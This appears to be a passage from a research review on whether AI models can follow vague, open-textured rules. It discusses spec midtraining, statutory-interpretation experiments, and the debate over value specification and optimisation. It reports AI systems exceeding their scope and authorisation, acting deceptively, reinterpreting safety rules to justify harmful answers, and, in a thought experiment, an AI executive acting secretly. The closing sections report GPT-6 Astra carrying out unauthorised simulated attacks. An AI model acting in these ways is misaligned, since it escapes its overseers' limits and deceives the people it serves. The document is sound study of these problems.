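The email tasks were outside the distribution of the fine-tuning examples, since the models had to use tools, notice the opportunity for themselves and accept their own replacement. But the spec addressed self-preservation directly, so the models could learn the right answer from it. The test shows that midtraining can lead models to apply a stated intention in a new setting, but it included no cases where the right answer was undetermined.

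Midtraining's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may disappear with enough fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining fixed and varied the fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Midtrained models did as well as the others with between a tenth and a sixtieth of the fine-tuning data. With 80,000 examples, however, Qwen3-32B did almost as well after fine-tuning with reasoning and no midtraining. Both versions then took almost no harmful actions, so only a harder test could show whether midtraining still helped.

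In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader raised a different worry, that a model that already has an identity might learn from the documents that people want it to display certain traits, and only pretend to have them. One of the researchers replied that the Llama models in the cheese experiment had no such identity yet. The team used models with an identity in the replacement tests because it wanted to know whether the method would work on finished models.

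Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided them into many subrules. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions, but they differed more in their effect on what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20 per cent with the rules alone to 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explained values. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6 per cent to 2 per cent with subrules and 0 with explained values. Fuller would probably have expected this, since someone who knows a rule's purpose has less excuse for reading it in a way that defeats that purpose.

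### When training rewards breaking the rule

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether reasons still help once later training rewards the wrong behaviour. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, a constitution with five rules, including one against helping anyone cause "serious harm". One version of the constitution gave no reasons. Another said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from support for America. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

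The original gpt-oss-20b, which had never learned the constitution, went from answering 8 per cent of such requests harmfully to 82 per cent in 60 steps of training. The models with constitutions had reached 60 per cent by then, and after 120 steps they answered harmfully about as often as the original model did after its training. Which constitution they had learned made little difference. A model that had never learned the rule against harm picked up the behaviour about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

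The constitutions did affect how the models reasoned. The trained models preceded 92 per cent of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for only 34 per cent of its harmful answers. "Serious" is an open-textured word, so the models could argue that a case fell outside it.

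This experiment is not a fair test of good reasons, because the third constitution gave an odd one. It said that models should refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a shiv, because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Later training often eroded the models' preference for America too. A reason that people would normally give might hold up better, but the experiment shows that attaching a reason to a rule is not enough to protect the rule.

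Other follow-up studies have had mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that one group found the benefits could persist through later training by trial and error, while another found they tended to disappear when developers trained a model to reason. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that midtraining improved Gemini 3 Flash on most safety tests, after many weeks without good results. Early versions could list the traits they were supposed to have but did not yet reliably act on them.

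The same team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, but it learned to ask even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every training example was sensible, but together they also fitted the rule "always ask". The document that worked best explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow a trait, although the team did not test this in a controlled comparison.

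### A couple in an elevator

Courts also use rules for interpreting other rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for them with a conversation in which GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A passenger tells GPT-4 that a deadly virus has put the city under lockdown. Then a couple who seem unaware of this get in and insist on going to the lobby.

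GPT-4 locked people in to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out because longer confinement might do more harm than good. The law was the same both times, but GPT-4 ranked the harms differently.

He and colleagues measure this kind of uncertainty with a set of "reasonable interpreters", each of which decides whether a response complies with a rule. To count as reasonable, an interpreter must rely on the rule's text, use a method with some legal or practical basis, and reason without contradicting itself. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y*, their disagreement about a scenario is the entropy

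D = −∑ P(y) log₂ P(y).

With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if the interpreters all agree, 1 if they split evenly, and about 0.72 if they split four to one.

In the first experiment, five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families applied 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude to scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the scenarios. The models then judged 5,000 conversations under the five most disputed rules, first without guidance and then with each of 12 methods of interpretation. One method was to read the rule narrowly, keeping to its words, and another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose. The other ten came from canons, the rules of thumb that American judges use for reading statutes.

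Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no guidance. Many interpretive canons reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about desiring humanity's benefit.

Narrowing the set of permitted methods can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot. Suppose 11 of 12 methods give the verdict "complies" and one gives "violates". The entropy is about 0.41. If a developer then permits only the method that gives "violates" and one of the others, the entropy rises to 1. A single canon that every model followed perfectly would remove the disagreement, but somebody would have to choose it, and narrow and broad readings sometimes give opposite verdicts.

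### Rewriting the rule until everyone agrees

Government agencies often clarify a vague statute by issuing more precise regulations. He and colleagues imitated this with a small model that proposed new wordings for a rule after seeing scenarios that had divided the interpreters. In one version, the model wrote ten candidates per round and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy, stopping when further rounds brought almost no improvement. In another, they trained the model with a reward for wordings that lowered entropy and stayed close to the original text. This time the interpreters were a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, using each of the 12 methods in turn.

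The table paraphrases the best revisions of five rules and gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
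| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by 72 to 95 per cent. Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning. But the interpreters may agree more because the revised rule requires less. For example, a chatbot that gives someone a soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but plainly complies with the revised one.

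He and colleagues also acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. The 12 interpreters were all the same model, so different models might agree less about the new wordings.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues objected that tightening a rule can hide a real moral disagreement. In reply, He and colleagues accept that vague wording is sometimes a reasonable compromise, because it leaves room for circumstances nobody foresaw. But they argue that it is less risky for courts than for AI developers, because a court's reading is public and a higher court can correct it, while the training of AI systems has no comparable safeguard.

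### Teaching by precedent

Developers could also leave a rule's wording unchanged and guide a model with precedents. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, proposes using precedents when members of the public help write a model's principles. At present, people can vote for a principle such as fairness without agreeing on what it requires. Caputo would have a language model generate concrete examples for each person who chose that principle, and the person would mark those that matched what they meant.

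Researchers could then look for people who had chosen different principles but made the same decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, two people can agree that a landlord should return a deposit without resolving their disagreement about justice. One may think so because the landlord promised to return it, and the other because the tenant is poor.

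Caputo had not tested the procedure and was unsure how to get a model to produce examples covering a word's full range of possible meanings, since models tend to produce typical ones. Relying mostly on typical examples would be a serious fault in the procedure, because typical cases need precedents least.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a model's training data with the earlier decisions that guide a judge, and asks what happens if they support several rules equally well. A judge then turns to considerations such as justice and policy, which matter more the further the new case is from the old ones. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe work by other researchers on repositories of past decisions that could guide AI systems. They think such methods are promising, but say AI systems cannot yet effectively make the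 complex value judgements these methods involve.

The philosopher John Horty gives a more exact account of what a precedent settles, and *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) applies it to Hart's park. Suppose a court bans a moped because its motor makes it fast enough to endanger pedestrians, although people ride it for recreation. The court has then ranked danger above recreation. A later court must ban a motor scooter that presents the same danger. It must admit a child's tricycle, because recreation is the only reason that applies. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has yet ranked, so the judge may decide either way, and her decision adds to the ranking.

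This gives a judge more guidance than asking whether a scooter looks more like a moped or a tricycle. But she still has to decide whether a particular scooter presents the same danger, and if it goes no faster than a jogger, that may be as hard as deciding whether it is a vehicle.

### Proof for the settled parts

Heydari and Leowald want software to prove legal conclusions where the law leaves no room for judgement, and to check only the form of the argument elsewhere. In their design, a language model translates a statute into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. Separate software with no language model then accepts or rejects the result. Catala treats a statute as a general rule with exceptions. The program follows the general rule if no exception applies, follows the exception if one does, and reports a conflict if two apply at once.

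Deadlines suit this method well. Suppose German law gives someone one month from an event on 31 January 2026. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the 28th. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. The software can check such a calculation for all possible dates.

The software can do much less with the American test for whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on commerce between states. The test has five questions, and one is whether the activity is "economic in nature". The language model would have to answer all five and justify each answer. The software would check that no question was missing and that the conclusion followed from the answers, but it could not check whether growing marijuana for one's own use is economic.

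An obvious objection is that most interesting legal questions are of this second sort. Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent keeps moving the boundary, as a Supreme Court decision did for home-grown marijuana. They concede that if the language model mistranslated the statute, the software would derive wrong conclusions from the mistranslation. To reduce this risk, they would test the programs on worked examples from legal commentaries and have experts read the code alongside the statute. They have not yet compared the design with other legal AI systems.

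They would also use the software's verdicts as a reward for training the language model, and they argue that the model could not game it. That seems plausible for deadlines, if the tests are good. But two arguments that disagree about whether an activity is economic could both pass every check of their form, so the model would not learn from those checks which answer was better.

### Who has the last word?

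Courts can reopen a question that precedent appears to have settled. Heydari and Leowald mention a federal appeals court that had ruled that a floating construction platform was not a vessel, and later treated that ruling as settling the status of a dredge. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision and held that the dredge was a vessel. The appeals court had followed its precedent consistently, but it had to give way because the Supreme Court had the authority to overrule it.

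For a model spec, that authority usually belongs to the developer. When Anthropic tried involving the public, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements for a constitution and cast over 38,000 votes, according to He and colleagues. The proposals included accepting people of all races and not training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. He and colleagues point out that the process left no record of debate like those courts use to work out what a legislature meant. Caputo adds that majority voting overrode substantial minorities.

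Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems should instead follow existing law where they can, because in a democracy legislatures and courts are publicly accountable in a way companies are not. They present this as a minimum standard, not a full account of how an AI should behave. An AI system would then rely on a statute defining motherhood to determine Beth's legal status.

But if Anna lives in a country with a different rule, someone has to decide whose law the system should follow. Kolt and colleagues say it could be the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

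## Are fuzzy concepts a real obstacle to alignment, or do capable models handle them by default?

Many people who work on AI expect a capable model to handle fuzzy concepts about as well as people do. They therefore expect these concepts to cause no more trouble than countries' differing definitions of motherhood, which lawyers have long coped with. Others think fuzzy concepts make alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, much harder. The two sides often argue about different things.

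Suppose a hospital lets an AI book treatments, but only for patients who consent. The AI might not know what consent is, and might count a nod from someone who has not understood the question as consent. It might know what consent is but book treatments without it, because its training rewarded full schedules. Or a patient with dementia might accept a treatment she once refused in writing, and people may have no settled view about whether she consents.

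The dispute therefore involves three separate questions: whether a model represents the concept, whether training makes the model act on it, and whether the concept gives any answer in a radically new situation. Greater capability should help a model learn what consent is, but it may do much less to make the model respect consent. If the concept of consent does not yet settle a new case, even a more capable model cannot discover the answer.

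### Why capable models might cope

People get by with fuzzy concepts. A park keeper can enforce a ban on vehicles for thirty years without deciding whether it covers a memorial truck. If someone brings one, the council can decide then. An AI that understood the ban as well as the keeper does would seem to need no better definition. Large models already predict many human judgements, and they share at least the broad outlines of many human concepts.

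Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, used this ability to argue that there was now much less reason to worry that human values are hard to specify. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had often raised this worry. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out. The man forgot to say that he wanted her unhurt. MIRI's Nate Soares made a similar point with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

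GPT-4 usually does what people mean even when their words allow something sillier, and it gives reasonable answers to most ethical questions. Barnett expected that people could soon describe an outcome to a model like this, ask whether it was good, and use the replies as a "human value function" that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person could. He emphasized that people can see and use the model's judgements, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

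Barnett said MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write a function that matches human judgement and to get an AI to maximise it. He took GPT-4 as evidence that writing the function is easier than MIRI had said. He quoted MIRI's own comparison with recognising cats in pictures, which a program can learn to do even though nobody can write a rule for it. He concluded that the complexity of human values mostly means that an AI has to learn them from data. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that the two of them had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

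Barnett's argument is persuasive about unstated intentions, since nobody needs to tell a current model that a woman rescued from a fire should also be unhurt. But his standard is the judgement of ordinary people, so the function has nothing to match in cases where people have no judgement yet. It may still return a single confident answer there without showing the other readings. It would also have to give the same answer when the question was rephrased, and the models in the insurance experiment often didn't.

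### Alignment by default

A function that scores outcomes does nothing until an AI acts on it. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) described how an AI might come to act on human values without special effort by its developers.

Wentworth began with how a model stores a concept. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about the trees, but would not mark which molecules make up a tree. By contrast, some neural networks that learn to predict things have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of such systems would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

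Developers would then train the network further on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy, and if people's ratings are very regular, the network may learn to predict the raters instead, like the system that predicts what a code reviewer would say. Wentworth suggested that bad data might be safer, because if the ratings are noisy enough, the network may never learn that predicting the raters scores better, and may use the concept of human values it already has.

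For this to work, the data must be good enough to direct the network to human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters behave. Wentworth admitted that such data may not exist. He gave this stage a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, assuming that the simple representation exists. He gave the whole path about a 10 per cent chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expected it to fail by producing a system that looks well behaved because its developers selected for that appearance.

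Even Wentworth, who made a well-known argument for alignment by default, gave it about a one in ten chance. He was optimistic that a model would represent human values but pessimistic that training would make the model pursue them. Later comparisons between models and people have made it more plausible that models represent human values, at least for familiar cases. The experiments with insecure code suggest that training tends to pick up concepts a model already has, as Wentworth hoped, although in those experiments it seems to have picked up the wrong one.

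### Understanding a value and pursuing it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting the AI to prefer what people value. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but are no reason to expect that anyone can. MIRI had earlier made the point by noting that people can learn that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraception.

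Another participant summarized the disagreement by saying that human values are complicated, so an AI is unlikely to acquire them by chance. But once a model like GPT-4 exists, the participant said, a programmer can point to roughly the right values with a very short instruction to call the model and ask it what is good. One of Yudkowsky's allies replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem.

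Others found this comparison unfair. A stranger on the phone would know little about the decision and think far more slowly than the AI, while a language model could be part of the system and use all of the system's information. This seems right, and it makes the model a much better adviser than the stranger, but it doesn't explain why the system would follow the advice.

One commenter thought the length of the instruction was the wrong thing to measure, because every goal becomes easier to specify as a model improves, including the wrong ones. A model that understands very well what is good for patients will also understand very well what patients say on feedback forms. If both goals lead to good results in training, the model's goal depends on which is simpler for it to learn, and greater knowledge may not change which one that is. The same problem arose for agents in CoinRun, where getting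 the coin and reaching the end of the level both led to good results in training.

Barnett's defenders asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. Developers can change how a model behaves by training it, and that is at least some evidence about whatever motivates it. One reader who shared MIRI's general view went further and said that current language models care about people's preferences. He worried about whether more powerful systems would do so robustly, which would require them to have no competing goals, extend the preferences correctly to new cases, and keep to them under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could make models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters.

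Most of this argument would be the same if human values were perfectly sharp. An engineer who only wanted an AI to keep a greenhouse at exactly 20 degrees would still have to make it pursue that temperature rather than a thermometer reading of 20. Barnett quotes a remark that most of the alignment problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing the target is a smaller part. On that view, fuzziness is a secondary difficulty, though Yudkowsky adds that aiming an AI at something complicated is harder and more dangerous than aiming it at something simple.

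### What happens when a system searches hard

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes how much can go wrong if an AI has nearly the right values. He first imagines a mind that shares human values except for boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third values everything humans do except conscious experience, and it makes real discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them.

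He does not expect such minds to notice their mistake, because they would judge the result by the values they have. He also says that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, though not all of them. He defends the essay's conclusion mostly in his earlier writing.

These examples are about values that are missing altogether, and a model trained on human writing has certainly met the idea of boredom. With open texture, rival readings of a concept differ only in unusual cases. This is still a worry because a powerful system may go looking for those cases. In his reply to Barnett, Soares said it is easy to work out how to get a woman in labour to hospital when the car has a flat tyre. He thinks the hard part is finding concepts that still give good results when a very capable system optimises for them, and he doubts that people can do this directly either.

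A calculation shows how search can turn a small disagreement into a large one. Suppose a system compares plans by a mistaken reading of what its users want. The mistaken reading and the right one agree about 999 plans in every 1,000. The remaining plan is bad on the right reading but scores higher than any ordinary plan on the mistaken one. If the system picks a plan at random, it goes wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. If it draws *n* plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, it goes wrong whenever the draw contains at least one bad plan, which has probability

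1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Plans the system compares | Chance that it chooses a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The mistaken reading would be 99.9 per cent accurate on randomly chosen plans in both the first row and the last.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the bad plans score highest. If they scored no better than the others on average, a search over 5,000 plans would choose a bad one only about 0.1 per cent of the time, the same rate as choosing at random. The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent, that the system always takes the top plan, and that the disputed plans are bad rather than just different.

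There is some reason to expect bad plans among the highest-scoring ones, because a plan can earn an extreme score by exploiting what the mistaken reading leaves out. For example, a robot can raise a rube's score by painting it blue. This won't happen with every pair of readings. If two readings of "vehicle" differ only about skateboards, an AI planning a quiet park has no special reason to fill it with skateboards.

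A system can also search less hard. Suppose it chooses at random from the best 10 per cent of a very large number of plans. All the bad plans are in that group, but they make up only 1 per cent of it, so the system has a 1 per cent chance of choosing one. If it chooses from the best 1 per cent, which still contains all the bad plans, the chance rises to 10 per cent. But a system that searches less hard usually misses the best of the good plans too, and a company whose competitors search harder may not want to accept that.

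Such restraint is often called soft optimisation. Yudkowsky told Barnett's readers that he would want an advanced AI to value it, along with low impact and accepting correction, but that human writing would not teach these concepts because people do not have those values. Someone replied that people write about all of these ideas, so a language model can learn what they mean. That is probably true, but the model would still have to act on them, and "low impact" is itself open-textured.

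Today's chatbots may seem to cope with fuzzy concepts partly because they do little searching of this kind. A model trained only to predict text writes something like a typical human answer, which is closer to a random draw than to the result of a search for the highest score. Developers add search when they train models by trial and error, or have an agent produce many plans and keep the one that scores best. Good behaviour in conversation is therefore limited evidence of how a model will behave when developers add search.

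### Toys made from brain tissue

A system that searches less hard creates fewer strange situations, but some will come up anyway. Armstrong invented one that people themselves are unsure how to judge. A company trains an AI to act as its chief executive, using examples of good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI avoids obvious tricks, such as hacking the computer that displays the price. Instead, it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and it gives prototypes to the shareholders at their annual meeting.

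The public is horrified, the government bans further production of the toys, and the company closes. But the shareholders now own the only ones. The bears listen supportively and manage their owners' social media accounts very well, and the owners gain popularity and status. The AI had planned all of this from the start.

During training, benefiting the shareholders and raising the share price went together, but under the plan the price goes to zero while the shareholders gain something else. Armstrong thinks this is fairly manageable, because one can try to estimate what the toys are worth to their owners and compare it with the loss. It is much harder to say whether making the toys was wrong. They are not human, and people keep pets that are less sentient than the toys. Armstrong said he would need to think more and learn more about whether the toys can suffer, and that he could decide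 either way.

An AI could know everything people have said about brain tissue, pets and business ethics, and sincerely aim to follow their views, and still not find an answer in them. Armstrong argues that people can still extend their values to such cases without doing anything stupid, even if their conclusions depend on which analogy they think of first. He wants an AI to have at least that skill.

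In the story, though, the AI's most obvious fault is that it decided alone and in secret. A human executive with the same idea would have to ask her board before growing anything from brain tissue, and the board might say no. This supports the view that people can settle hard cases as they arise, provided the AI brings those cases to them first.

Armstrong answers that a very capable AI can't avoid such cases just by declining to make the toys. It might hire someone who will use the salary to make them at home, and if it can predict this, it has to decide whether to hire someone else at greater cost. We don't blame human employers for what their staff do with their wages, but human employers can seldom foresee it. People have also never had to settle whether the same excuse should apply to an AI that foresees nearly everything.

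The scope of the AI's job therefore matters a lot. One reply to Barnett imagined an AI that builds brain-scanning equipment and then shuts itself down. It might not need to think about anything outside one room, let alone solve problems in moral philosophy. An AI that runs large parts of an economy would meet many more undetermined cases. Soares suggested the best general solution is probably to have the AI defer to what careful people would conclude, but he warned against using a language model's imitation of those people. Small errors in the model's imitation of human reflection could grow into very different conclusions.

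### Does open texture limit what people can delegate?

In *Metis AI* (2026), Xiang Li of Massachusetts General Hospital goes further than Armstrong, arguing that AI cannot reliably take over some tasks that people do entirely on computers, such as planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagree about how aggressive the treatment should be. Li attributes this to five properties of the tasks themselves, which he says larger models or more data will not overcome, and concludes that people should lead on such tasks, with AI in support.

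One of the five properties is "normative open texture". A task has this property if it involves applying a rule or value that is vague, changing or permanently disputed, so the rule or value alone doesn't determine what to do in new cases. Li bases this on Hart, Wittgenstein and the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that people will always legitimately disagree about concepts like justice and democracy. Li also borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between lacking information and interpreting the same information differently. Li thinks AI can help when information is missing, but that only people can resolve differences in interpretation, by negotiating with one another.

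The reasoning has a gap because open texture alone cannot explain why a human should do the task. If a rule doesn't settle a case, it doesn't settle it for a human either. In Li's own test case, a researcher has to judge whether her project has made "reasonable progress" under a grant's vague terms. Li specifies that nobody else is involved, nothing is irreversible and nobody is legally liable. An AI could read the same terms and lab notes, and it is hard to see what the researcher knows about "reasonable" that the AI could not learn.

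Li writes that AI "requires operationalized definitions to function". That was true of the early legal programs, but not of language models, which learn words from use, as people do. Language models apply those words inconsistently, but developers can measure this fault and may be able to reduce it, so it is not proof of a permanent limit.

In an open case, a human judge has authority. But this is close to another of Li's five properties, the need for a specific person who answers for the outcome, and Li insists that a task can have one property without the others. If a task doesn't need an accountable person, its open texture gives much less reason to keep AI out.

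The limit is also less lasting than Li suggests, at least for any particular case. Once a legislature has decided that Beth is the mother, a clerk or a computer can apply its decision to the next family. But new cases will keep appearing, and somebody will always have to decide them first. Li seems right that more capable models cannot remove that need. Whether people should ever let an AI make those decisions is a political question that neither the concept nor the model's capability settles.

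### Did GPT-6.1 Astra misunderstand "scope"?

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also fell short in telling users what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in it than in its predecessor.

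"Scope" is an open-textured word. If someone asks an AI agent to repair a program, nearly everyone would agree that it may edit the faulty file but may not use a colleague's password that it finds. People might disagree about whether it may install a new software library or change a setting that other programs share. GPT-6.1 Astra might have read "scope" too broadly, or it might have recognised the limits and exceeded them.

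Published accounts of the model do not show which of these explanations is correct. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Training for persistence may have taught it a broader idea of what a task includes, or made it give finishing the task more weight than staying within bounds. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name them.

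The evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, is better. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unauthorised attack on the simulated supply chain, the outside software that a target relies on, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

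In some tests, the instructions said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, which leaves much less room for a different reading, but the model still attacked unlisted targets. AISI also found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, for example because it was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

If a model writes that an action is out of scope and does it anyway, it has applied the concept of scope correctly but failed to obey the limit. The excuse that nobody had forbidden the action is a little closer to a dispute about meaning, since it depends on reading "scope" as a list of prohibitions rather than permissions. The excuse that the action was harmless resembles Fuller's argument for releasing the sleeping passenger, because both appeal to a limit's purpose over its wording. But unlike a judge, the model had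 not been given the authority to make that argument.

These results have limits. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards. It said the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have affected some of its behaviour, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour, and GPT-6.1 Astra may not have failed for the same reasons as GPT-6 Astra.

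To separate the two explanations more directly, researchers could take each action that went too far, describe it to the same model in a new conversation as another agent's action, and ask whether it was within scope. They could then compare the model's answers with people's, as in the insurance experiment. A mismatch would suggest that the model had misread the limit. If the model and people both classify the action as out of scope, a clearer definition of "scope" would probably not have prevented the action.
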